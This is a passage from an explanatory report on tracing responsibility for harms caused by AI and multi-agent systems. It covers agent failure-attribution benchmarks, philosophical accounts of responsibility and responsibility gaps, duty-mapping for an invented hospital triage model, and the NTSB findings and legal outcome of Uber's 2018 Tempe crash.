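Those figures come from two methods. GPT-4o was best at naming the agent when it read the whole log at once, and best at finding the step when it went through the log one step at a time. It found the right step in only about 9% of cases when it read the whole log, fewer than the 12% or so expected from guessing.

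Results have improved a lot since then. The best recent ones come from *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026), which traces the handovers between agents backward from the final answer and gives a model the connected steps in detail and a brief overview of the whole run. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) follows how each error spreads or keeps agents stuck in a loop. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces another benchmark, TraceElephant, which includes the prompts and other inputs each agent received and lets an investigator rerun the system.

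| Study | Failed runs | Correct answer available? | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Who&When | Average of with and without | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o | Who&When | No | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| Luo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Who&When | Yes | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Luo and colleagues, GLM-5.3-Flash | Who&When | Yes | 66.3% | 46.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | TraceElephant | Yes | 66.7% | 33.3% |
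| Luo and colleagues, GLM-5.3-Flash | LongRCA | No | 52.3% | 23.6% |

(Liao and colleagues report the two parts of Who&When separately, and the table combines them in proportion to their size.)

Naming the agent that caused a failure is easier than finding the step where it happened, because an agent may act many times in one run. A guess at the wrong step can therefore still land on the right agent, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes. Long runs also make the step harder to find. In the LongRCA benchmark, where runs average 156 steps, guesses fell within five steps of the right one only 36% of the time.

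Comparisons between methods are unreliable, and small differences in the table mean little, because a method's results can differ considerably when others rerun it. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that its method found the right step in 52% of the runs from automatically generated systems and 29% of those from a hand-built one. Luo and colleagues got 41% and 10% when they reran the method with GLM-5.3-Flash.

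An accuracy of about 47% is useful to a developer who needs somewhere to start looking. Zhang and colleagues found that even their weak methods identified the agent that caused the most failures across many runs. But someone investigating harm to one patient can't average over many runs, and in a single case the best methods identify the wrong step more often than not and the wrong agent about three times in ten.

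### Why experts disagree about the step

On Who&When, Claude Sonnet 5.5 identified the right step for one fewer run than the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash did. This may be because the labels are debatable, so a model that reasons better doesn't always match them.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that there is often no single right answer to which step caused a failure. Three experts independently marked every step they thought contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by only one. Some disagreements came from different ideas of a good run. For example, one analyst may expect an agent to search the web first, while another thinks it reasonable to start by writing code.

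This probably overstates the disagreement about *decisive* errors. Because In and colleagues let experts mark as many steps as they liked, a strict expert would mark minor slips that a lenient one ignored. Researchers who ask for a single step and give written rules get better agreement. Chen and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.64 for steps and 0.72 for agents, where 1 is perfect. *TrajAudit* (2026), which covers coding agents, reports 0.78 for steps on a similar scale. Still, according to *DeFA* (2026), some cases in a newer version of Who&When have more than one acceptable answer.

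In and colleagues go further and argue that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse at this task than they are. When they ran a model several times and compared its ranking of suspicious steps with the experts' ranking, the two matched far better than chance. On the longer runs, for instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, where random guessing scored 0.13 and a perfect match would score 1. This is good evidence that models can find steps that plausibly caused the failure, but naming the decisive step is a different and harder task.

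Rerunning the system can settle some disputes. *TrajAudit* corrected the step that its experts had blamed and let the agent continue from there. The paper acknowledges that success after such a correction supports the claim that the step was on a causal path to the failure, but does not prove that it was the only cause. Correcting a different step might also have worked.

### Blaming the checker

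Written rules improve agreement partly by deciding in advance which correction counts when several would have worked. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest. In TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues instead look for the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent assigned to check facts misses it, they attribute the failure to the checker, because the run could still have recovered until then.

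The two rules can give different answers in the invented hospital. Suppose the hospital replaces the model with three agents. A reader summarises the letter and leaves out the patient's weight loss. A sorter marks the case routine, which is reasonable given the summary. A checker, which can see both the letter and the mark, approves it. Either a correct summary or a proper check would have saved the appointment. Both failures are causes under the NESS test, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1 under Chockler and Halpern's formula.

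| Rule | Checker's instructions | Agent at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error | Either of those below | Reader |
| Last missed chance to recover | Compare the mark with the letter | Checker |
| Last missed chance to recover | Make sure that the form is complete | Reader |

The last two rows differ only in the checker's duty. The agents do exactly the same things, and the same corrections would save the patient. A checker told to look for blank fields might still happen to notice the weight loss, so in a purely causal sense the run could still have recovered. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, that possibility doesn't count because noticing the weight loss was not the checker's job. The choice of step is therefore normative, because it depends on what each agent was supposed to do.

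Choosing the earliest step isn't neutral either. It treats introducing an error as worse than failing to catch it, which suits a developer who wants to stop errors at the source but also excuses a checker that does nothing. Under either rule, someone must first decide what counts as a mistake. Correcting the sorter's mark would also have saved the patient, and the sorter escapes blame only because we think it made sensible use of a bad summary. Even so, the easiest fix might be to let the sorter see the whole letter.

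*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that is harder to trace to a single cause. A user asked a team of agents to estimate the earnings from collecting bottles, using prices from Wikipedia. The recycling expert repeatedly failed to find a price, so the validation expert used an assumed one. The validation expert later said that someone should recheck Wikipedia, but the system ignored the warning and finished with the wrong answer. Xia and colleagues identify the use of the assumed price as the decisive error. Someone else could reasonably choose the failure to find a price or the decision to finish despite the warning.

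Xia and colleagues also found that language models often blame verification agents wrongly, because earlier errors first become visible during verification. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that blaming the last visible error "confuses detection with cause". But verification agents were also among the most common true sources of failure in Xia and colleagues' data. And a model that blames the checker in the hospital example would be wrong under Who&When's rule and right under TraceElephant's, so these benchmarks partly measure whether a model follows each benchmark's own convention for assigning blame. Liao and colleagues build such a convention into their method. When several corrections seem able to rescue a run, predefined principles favour blaming the agent that introduced the error over those that passed it on.

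Chen and colleagues' convention makes sense for debugging. Developers add checkers because they expect other agents to make mistakes, and a checker that misses one plain error will probably miss more. The convention becomes risky when people apply it to human reviewers such as clinicians, because every uncorrected error then counts as the reviewer's failure. Kroll and colleagues criticize this shift of blame. In the fault tree, reviewers who saw the model's mark missed five times as many errors as those who didn't. Before blaming a reviewer, an investigator should find out whether that person had the time, information and authority to correct the mark, and whether anyone had measured how often reviewers succeed.

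It may help to record two steps rather than choose one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the origin, where a run first went off course in a way that led to the failure, from the decisive step, whose correction would have avoided the failure. It treats the two as answers to different questions. An investigator could also list later chances to recover and name who was supposed to take each one.

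### From an agent to a person

Suppose everyone agrees that the checker caused the harm. The checker is software, and the hospital can't ask it to explain itself to the patient's family or compensate them. The people behind it are the engineer who wrote its instructions, whoever chose the underlying model, and the manager who decided that an AI check was enough without a clinician's. The log of what the agents wrote contains none of their decisions.

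Better records help investigators trace a failure to the people involved. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably identify the fault in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, because the logs record the agents' outputs but not their inputs. When an AI investigator could see the agents' inputs and configuration, its accuracy rose from 17% to 30% in finding the faulty step and from 54% to 66% in naming the agent at fault. An agent that appears to be at fault may have followed a bad prompt or never received a crucial fact. People write the prompts and configurations, so a hospital that records who changed and approved them can continue the investigation beyond the agents' logs.

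Sometimes a harm can't be traced to one person. Wang and colleagues describe a failed run in which the user wanted somewhere within a five-minute walk. The planning agent noted the limit, but the agent searching the web overlooked it, and they consider it unclear which agent was at fault. The engineers responsible for the two agents could also disagree about whether a planner must repeat a condition or a searcher must keep track of it. A web page might also have changed without warning, in which case an agent may be at fault even though no engineer was careless. In TraceElephant, agents that dealt with the web or edited files and code accounted for roughly half of the failures or more.

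Even a complete history of prompts and approvals would show only who contributed to the harm, not whether those people had a duty to act differently or deserve blame. How much it matters to them whether blame goes to the earliest error or the last missed chance depends on how the work was divided. If one engineer wrote the instructions for both the reader and the checker, blaming either agent leads back to that engineer. If the hospital bought the two agents from different companies, the choice could decide which company has to answer to the patient.

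## What it means to be responsible, and how duties are assigned in advance

When a patient is diagnosed late, the family might say that the model, the clinician and the software company were all responsible, but mean something different each time. They might mean that the model caused the delay, that it was the clinician's job to catch the error, and that the company should pay compensation. Because "responsible" can have any of these meanings, people can argue at length about who was responsible even when they agree on the facts.

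In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) separate the meanings of "responsible" using the template "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The team includes engineers, lawyers and philosophers at the University of York, and they want people from all three fields to be able to use the result.

### Actors, occurrences and four senses

An actor can be an AI system, an individual or an institution, such as a company or a regulator. An AI system can cause harm and have tasks to perform, but Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot owe duties, be liable or deserve blame. No legal system treats AI as a legal person, and Porter and colleagues do not consider it a moral agent because it cannot choose to act differently. Other philosophers deny that AI is a moral agent because it lacks consciousness or understanding. Institutions can be responsible in every sense,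 although Porter and colleagues trace an institution's moral agency to its members.

The seven kinds of occurrence are an AI system's decisions, actions and omissions; the decisions, actions and omissions of people and institutions; and consequences, such as an injury. In the invented hospital, the wrong mark is an AI decision, the staffing plan is a human decision and the patient's late treatment is a consequence. Someone may be responsible for one of these but not the others, so asking who was responsible "for the incident" is too vague.

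The senses of "responsible" come from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Porter and colleagues use four of them and divide the moral sense in two:

| Sense | Meaning | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | A is a cause of O | A passes the NESS test; A need not be the only or main cause |
| Role | A has a task, a moral duty or a legal duty concerning O | None, but a good assignment is clear, suited to the context, achievable and free of conflict |
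| Legal liability | A is open to punishment or has to pay compensation for O | For most crimes, forbidden conduct with intention, recklessness or knowledge; for negligence, a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused and that falls within the duty's scope |
| Moral attributability | O is A's own doing | A caused O, could practically have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences |
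| Moral accountability | A deserves blame for O | O is attributable to A, and A fell short of a moral duty or a general standard of care |

Some of these senses are necessary for others:

| Sense | Necessary for |
|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Legal liability and moral attributability |
| Legal duty | Legal liability |
| Moral duty or general moral standard | Moral accountability |
| Moral attributability | Moral accountability |

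Being responsible in one sense is not enough to make someone responsible in another. NHS England advises people investigating patient safety incidents not to use the word "cause", because staff associate it with blame. Porter and colleagues think this worry is overstated, since a cause is only the first of several things an accuser has to establish. However, their table has at least one exception. *What's my role?* points out that an employer can be liable for an employee's negligence without having caused anything itself.

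Porter and colleagues apply the framework to an imaginary crewless cargo ship. A remote operator sees that it will hit another vessel, but the radio link drops before the operator can act. The ship's AI takes over, but its cameras are caked in salt. It fails to identify the other vessel in time, and several sailors die. The failure to send a command is not morally attributable to the operator, who had no way to send one. If the operator could have warned the other crew and did not, that is a separate omission and may deserve blame. The owner could have foreseen the danger and had the cameras cleaned. A lawyer for the families might prefer to sue over the cameras, because it is easier to prove poor maintenance than to trace the AI's failure back to someone's mistake.

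### Does AI leave a gap?

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) discusses harms that can't be traced to neglected equipment, such as a camera. Usually, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as specified. Matthias thinks this rule makes sense because the manual gives the operator control over the machine. If a candle burns a house down, we blame the person who lit it, but if it explodes, we blame the manufacturer.

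Matthias argues that machines that learn upset this arrangement. Suppose the lifts in an office tower adapt to traffic and one day leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the company. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since leaving the factory. Some systems learn by trial and error, so their designers have to allow errors. Nobody has enough control over such a machine to be justly responsible for what it does, and Matthias thinks society will not give these machines up. Having a person check every output would not always help. One of Matthias's examples is a system that detects lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist, and nobody would need the system if a pathologist were available to check it.

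Part of this argument does not apply to a model that stops learning before release, since its makers can test the version people will use. The rest still applies, because nobody can read a neural network's rules from its internal numbers or say in advance which letter it will get wrong.

The central question is how much a person has to foresee to be responsible. Matthias says that a statistic about how well most lifts perform is no guarantee against errors, and so doesn't help decide who is responsible. That is hard to accept, because a known error rate lets people foresee harm without knowing who will suffer it. If the invented hospital receives 5,000 urgent letters a year and knows that the model marks 2% of them routine, it should expect about 100 wrong marks, even though it cannot predict which patients will be affected. A drunk driver cannot predict whom the car will hit either. The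 driver may have had no control at the moment of the crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink, which the driver did control. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might similarly be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings.

Many philosophers now doubt that there is a responsibility gap. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls people who think nobody can close the gap "fatalists", and those who think existing institutions can cope "deflationists". Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates one. Kiener (2025) argues that the real difficulty is an abundance of responsibility, because many people are responsible for the same harm. Oimann and Tollon say in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that the dispute partly repeats an older one about how resentment and similar attitudes relate to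 being responsible.

Some also suspect that talk of responsibility gaps is convenient for the people who would otherwise have to answer. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) use the term "agency laundering" for obscuring one's own responsibility by letting a technology take the action. A manager in the invented hospital would be doing this if they cut the hours for reviewing letters and then told a family that "the system classified the letter". Porter and colleagues say that responsibility for AI must trace back to people and institutions, unless we accept that it can disappear.

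But sometimes it may be right to blame nobody. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, we do not blame the technician or anyone else, and society bears the cost. Something similar could happen at the invented hospital if the company tested the model properly, the managers paid for a thorough review, and the clinician read with care, but a misleading letter still fooled both the model and the clinician. The family would be owed an explanation and perhaps money, which an investigation and an insurance scheme could provide without finding anyone at fault. An investigator should conclude that nobody is to blame only after finding out whether anyone had measured the error rate and acted on it.

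### Could a gap be welcome?

Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) assume that responsibility gaps exist and argue that we have some reason to want them. They imagine a government choosing between officials and an AI system to decide who receives financial aid. Both would make the same number and kinds of errors. If officials decided, some of them would be responsible for wrongly refusing aid, which would be bad for them as well as for the applicants.

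Being to blame for a harm is bad for a person partly because of what follows, such as dismissal or guilt, but Munch and colleagues think it is also bad in itself. Suppose your daughter and another person both die in a fight that one of them wrongfully started, and only you will ever see the evidence of who started it. You would still hope that it was not your daughter. John Danaher had already argued that machines could relieve people of the burden of tragic choices, but Munch and colleagues' argument also covers ordinary decisions.

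One objection is that officials would also lose the chance to be responsible for doing right. Munch and colleagues reply that doing wrong can matter more than doing right. For example, one recruiter might judge two applications correctly, while another judges three correctly and rejects a fourth out of racial prejudice. If a right decision scored +10 and a wrong one −10, both recruiters would total 20, yet most of us would rather be the first.

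The argument is at best a tiebreaker. Its proponents largely accept this, since they claim only that there is one reason in favour of a gap, which others can outweigh. It is also weakest for honest mistakes. An official who refuses aid because of a misleading document has hardly done wrong, so replacing that official with an AI spares the official little, while the applicant loses a person who could be asked to explain. In *What's my role?*, Ryan and colleagues reject leaving gaps alone. They want to close them to learn from mistakes and to keep people out of positions where they would be unfairly blamed, not to punish anyone.

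A gap also spares people only if nobody is working next to the machine. In the hospital somebody is.

### The person nearest the machine

Even when someone is at fault, it can be impossible to work out who. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to what a large organisation does that no one's share is clear. In a responsibility gap, by contrast, nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Outsiders often can't tell the two apart, and in both cases they tend to blame the most visible person.

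*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and one pilot raised the nose when he needed to lower it. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, so the right action seemed to make matters worse. Airbus knew that sensors on this model could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots.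 The autopilot had not malfunctioned under the certification rules, under which such a system counts as working if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over.

Elish allows that the pilots made mistakes and that operators sometimes escape blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no sign of trouble except their patients' pain, and by the time the story became public, investigators had spent months on it and traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that operators are more likely to become crumple zones when an accident is immediately famous and they seem to have had a chance to prevent it. Her inference is plausible, but it rests on a handful of cases and on press coverage, not on court decisions.

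*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) warns that clinicians may absorb legal liability for harm involving AI, much as a heat sink draws unwanted heat out of a system. In the paper's example, a tool recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes, and the clinician can accept or override the recommendation. The clinician may not know that the tool is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and its advice may make the clinician doubt a sound judgment. If the patient is harmed, the clinician is the easiest person to sue under English law. A claim against the software company requires proof of a defect in a product that hardly anyone can inspect. Suing the clinician takes less evidence, and the hospital, as employer, can afford to pay.

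*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that this does not fully protect the clinician, because a lawsuit still harms them professionally and personally. It adds that a company with no prospect of paying damages has little reason to make its product better than profit requires. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* differed on who would be liable for a bad recommendation. One expected that if a patient died by suicide after a psychiatrist had trusted the machine, it would still be "the psychiatrist's fault".

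All of this is based on legal reasoning and expectation, not on a count of actual judgments against clinicians who used AI. (Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust, declares being "a potential liability sink" as a competing interest.) There is at least one clear case outside medicine. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, only the safety driver faced criminal liability.

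Lawton and colleagues suggest that the tool could predict the results of each treatment instead of recommending insulin, and the clinician and patient could then decide together. In the invented hospital, the model might highlight worrying sentences and leave the mark to the clinician. The clinician would then make a real decision, but the hospital would save less time, and saving time was its reason for buying the model.

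### Drawing the duties before anything goes wrong

Ryan and colleagues propose a way to spot a future liability sink early enough to reassign some of the work. A team that includes clinicians, engineers, safety experts and lawyers draws a diagram of who has to do what. The diagram contains actors, occurrences and resources. A resource is something one actor produces and another relies on, such as a dataset or a prediction.

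The team starts with the people, institutions and AI systems involved in development and daily use. It lists what they do and rely on in daily use, then works back to the development tasks those depend on. Next, it draws lines to show which actors are responsible for an occurrence in one of the four senses, use a resource, are subordinate to another actor or act in another's place. The "uses" lines are particularly informative because they show how one person's poor work affects others.

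The team then goes through the diagram using seven guidewords, a technique borrowed from hazard studies in the process industries. For each occurrence, the team asks whether it could be insufficient, assigned to the wrong actor, overloaded, duplicated or in conflict with another, missing, early or late, or incorrect in some other way. Each problem may lead to a new task, which also needs an owner.

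### A predictor of diabetes complications

Ryan and colleagues tried the method on a tool they were developing. The tool estimates whether a patient with type 2 diabetes has a high or low risk of a complication, such as a heart attack, in the next six months, and lists the factors that most influenced the result, such as body mass index. The clinician sees the output during a consultation and is free to disagree with it.

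The first diagram included people and organizations well outside the consulting room. The developer trained the model on a patient database that an unknown number of clinical staff had maintained over many years in different clinics. Several companies supplied software tools. One public body approved safety assessments of medical devices, and another issued the clinical guidelines that helped the developer separate high risk from low. The diagram also showed the clinician, who had a duty of care, and the patient, who answered questions. One box, for good practice in developing medical AI, had no actor attached because no established guidance existed.

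The guidewords produced these problems, among others:

| Occurrence or resource | Guideword | Problem | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tools | Insufficient | Nobody knows their quality, and bugs could affect predictions | Assess the tools |
| Patient database | Insufficient | Values are missing and the data are unevenly distributed | Check the data and compensate where possible |
| Prediction | Insufficient | It is inconsistent or misleading | Use the explanation; follow patients' progress |
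| Prediction | Conflict | It is wrong and sways the clinician | The same, and put clinical expertise first |
| Prediction | Conflict | It is right but the clinician disagrees | The same, and put clinical expertise first |
| Explanation | Insufficient | It adds little insight | Talk to the patient; put clinical expertise first |
| Treatment | Incorrect | The prediction leads to the wrong choice | Talk to the patient; use the explanation; put clinical expertise first |

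The first two rows are gaps in the ordinary sense. Nobody was assigned to assess the software tools, which might include general-purpose libraries never meant for safety-critical work. Ryan and colleagues added that task and gave the developer the task of checking the data before training.

The other five remedies rely at least partly on the clinician. Ryan and colleagues warn that the extra tasks could overload the clinician and lengthen consultations, and that a tool meant to help may increase the clinician's burden of risk. In their revised diagram, a developer who neglects the data is morally responsible for the poor training, but people would probably hold the clinician to account for the wrong treatment.

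Two of the remedies are also weaker than they look. The explanation is supposed to help with four of the problems, but the analysis found that it may give little insight, because the same factors can influence high-risk and low-risk results similarly. Putting clinical expertise first would preserve the mistake when the clinician is wrong and the prediction is right. Following patients' progress would help more, since it could show whether the tool or the clinician is usually right when they disagree.

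### Four duties for the invented hospital

The same guidewords can be applied to one failure mode in the invented hospital, the model marking an urgent letter routine:

| Guideword | What the hospital might find |
|---|---|
| Insufficient | The company tested the model on very few letters about rare cancers |
| Misassigned | The clinician is supposed to notice if errors become more common, but sees one letter at a time |
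| Overloaded | The clinician has two hours to review 200 routine-marked letters, or 36 seconds each |
| Duplicated | The company and the hospital each have a definition of "urgent", and the two conflict |
| Missing | Nobody compares late diagnoses with the model's marks |
| Early or late | The hospital hears about an update after the company has installed it |
| Incorrect | The clinician uses an outdated referral guideline |

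The next step is to write duties that deal with these problems. First attempts tend to be poor, and the four York criteria for a good assignment help to show why:

| Party | First attempt | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Software company | Make sure that the model is safe | Before each update, test the model on a fixed set of urgent letters, including some about rare cancers, and tell the hospital how many it missed |
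| Hospital managers | Provide a thorough review and cut clinicians' hours by a fifth | Allow two minutes for each routine-marked letter, and have someone compare late diagnoses with the model's marks |
| Clinician | Catch every wrong mark | Read each routine-marked letter in full, and tell the managers if time runs out |
| Regulator | Check the model's accuracy | Approve the tool only after seeing how many wrong marks get past the model and a reviewer together |

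The first version of the company's duty is unclear because nobody could say when the company had fulfilled it. The better version is clear and suits this failure mode. One hospital may have too few letters about rare cancers to make it achievable, so the company would have to collect them from several. The engineer who runs the test may also face a conflict if they have a deadline for releasing the update. Thompson advises large organisations to give conflicting responsibilities to different people, and that advice applies here.

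The managers' first duty contains a conflict. The second duty is clear and suits the problem, but at two minutes a letter, 200 letters take six hours and 40 minutes, more than three times the present allowance. The managers cannot meet this duty unless the finance director pays for those hours, so the finance director belongs in the diagram. The target for cutting hours also has to be removed, or the conflict will remain even though the duty no longer mentions it.

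No clinician could catch every wrong mark. Reading each letter in full is a clear task that suits a clinician's training, but it is achievable only once the managers have met their own duties, and it conflicts with the rota if they send the clinician to another clinic halfway through. The clinician therefore has a duty to speak up when time runs out, so that the managers know about a problem the clinician would otherwise struggle with alone.

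The regulator's first duty does not suit the context, since patients' safety depends on the review as well as the model. The better version is clear but seems circular, because the regulator needs evidence from the tool's use before it can allow that use. The hospital could avoid this problem by having clinicians review old letters whose outcomes it already knows, under realistic time limits. The regulator would also need to have no target for approving tools quickly that conflicted with waiting for the results.

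Suppose the hospital adopts these duties, the managers leave the allowance at 36 seconds, and the clinician reports the shortage of time and then misses an urgent letter. The clinician helped cause the delay and had a duty to read the letter, but could not practically have read every letter, and so does not meet the York conditions for moral blame. The managers could have provided the time and knew what might happen without it. If nobody had written the duties down, the managers could more easily say that reviewing letters was the clinician's job.

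### Where judgment comes in

Applying the diagram to such cases still requires judgement. Ryan and colleagues say that criteria for judging who is accountable "may be highly subjective", because they may depend on how important each person's contribution was. People can also dispute what "practically" and "reasonably" mean. For example, if the managers said they had no money for more hours, people would disagree about whether that left them no choice.

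The result also depends on what the team chooses to include in its diagram, as in STPA. Ryan and colleagues accept that nobody can record every decision that affects safety. They have not settled how to include people who have no task in the system but could be harmed by it, such as pedestrians.

There is little evidence yet that the method prevents harm. Ryan and colleagues support it with expert and peer review and with the missing tasks they found in their own tool. A better test would be to check whether the diagram anticipated the causes of a later accident, but, as they say, causing one would be unethical.

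A duty does not bind anyone merely because it appears in the diagram, and the same is true of a rule from an STPA. A duty can also bind someone without appearing in the diagram. Porter and colleagues allow for failures to assign a duty that someone should have had, and a person can still deserve blame for falling short of the care that anyone would expect. For example, if a manager learns that the model is missing cancers and does nothing, the fact that the diagram gave nobody the job is no excuse.

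## Three incidents traced to designers, operators and regulators

A car that Uber was testing in 2018, the Boeing 737 MAX and a group of AI agents at OpenAI all caused harm in ways that someone had at least partly foreseen. Uber's staff knew of several separate dangers but never analysed them together. Boeing listed the decisive failure but rated it too low. OpenAI had seen early signs of the behaviour weeks before the attack.

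### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

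The Uber division that ran the tests had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations doubled as safety manager. Even so, its staff had anticipated most of what went wrong:

| Known problem | What Uber did | Remaining safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians cross away from crosswalks | Trained drivers for it, but did not program the software to expect it | Safety driver |
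| The software detects dangers that are not there | Delayed emergency braking by one second | Safety driver |
| Volvo's radar could interfere with Uber's | Switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during tests | Uber's more limited braking, then the safety driver |
| Drivers use their phones | Banned phones, but rarely checked the video from inside the car | The driver's self-discipline |

Each measure made some sense for the problem it addressed. A fault tree would have shown that nearly every route to a collision included a driver who was not watching the road. In autumn 2017 Uber also removed the second employee from each car, which let it run more cars.

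The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away. The software then classified her as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
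| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The wrong labels mattered mainly because each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been. As a result, it kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object. An analyst who wrote "misclassifies pedestrian" in a worksheet would have discovered this only by tracing the effect into the part of the software that predicted movement.

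With 1.2 seconds left, the software recognised an emergency and began its one-second delay, without alerting Vasquez. After the delay, Uber's design allowed hard braking only if it would prevent the collision. Hard braking would not have prevented it, so the car sounded an alarm and began to slow gently. It hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. When Volvo simulated the crash with its own braking system switched on, the car missed her in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the others. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre's track test found that an ordinary Volvo of the same model would stop in time or slow down sharply.

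The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. Vasquez looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving.

Investigators described this as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system because it rarely fails. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had a camera recording her, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the videos before the crash.

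Arizona did not require Uber to apply for permission or submit a safety plan before testing its self-driving car, because there was a person in the car. The federal road safety agency asked companies for safety self-assessments but neither required nor approved them. California had regulated such tests since 2014, so a stricter approach was available. When the NTSB published its report 20 months after the crash, other companies could still test in Arizona as Uber had.

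The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight.

### Who answered for the Tempe crash

In *What's my role?*, Ryan and colleagues set these findings beside each party's duties and the legal outcome. Slightly simplified, their table reads:

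| Finding | Party | Good practice or training to follow | Legal duty | A cause? | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive driver | Safety driver | Her training | Yes | Yes | Pleaded guilty to endangerment |
| Little monitoring of the driver | Uber | None identified | None | Yes | Not tested |
| Poor risk analysis | Uber | Risk assessment practice | None known | Yes | Not tested |
| Disabled automatic braking | Uber | Risk assessment practice | None known | Yes | Not tested |
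| Weak safety culture | Uber | Safety practice | None known | Yes | Not tested |
| Pedestrian's behaviour | Herzberg | Not applicable | Crossed illegally | Yes | None |
| Weak state and federal oversight | Regulators and lawmakers | Not available | Not available | Yes | None |
| Emergency response | Emergency services | Not applicable | Yes | No | None |

Uber accounts for four of the seven causes, and no court tested its liability for any of them. Herzberg's family settled with the company, which did not admit liability. Ryan and colleagues call the settlement a missed opportunity to learn how civil law applies to such cases. They list Uber's legal duties as "none known", which probably means that they knew of no specific rules, since a company that tests cars on public roads generally owes other people reasonable care even without a specific regulation.

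One of their moral judgments is also debatable. They hold Uber morally responsible for its weak safety culture but only causally responsible for the poor risk analysis, because staff worked under heavy pressure to deliver and felt discouraged from raising concerns. Those conditions could excuse an engineer, but they are a weak excuse for the company, which had much more control over its deadlines and how managers treated people who complained.

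The local prosecutor had worked with Uber before and passed the case to Yavapai County because of the conflict of interest. In a March letter, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) notes that the office did not explain its decision. Clearing Uber removed the conflict, so the case went back to the local prosecutor.

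Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, which questions whether anyone could respond instantly in such a situation. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Her lawyers said she had been reading work messages on a second phone and that Uber should share the blame.

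Uber had Vasquez watch the road and also record unusual events on a tablet, which a colleague used to do. A prosecutor was therefore wrong to tell the judge that she "had one job and one job only", to watch the road. The extra job does not excuse her, because she was not using the tablet when the crash happened. But by combining the two jobs, Uber had removed the person most likely to notice her using her phone.

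### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

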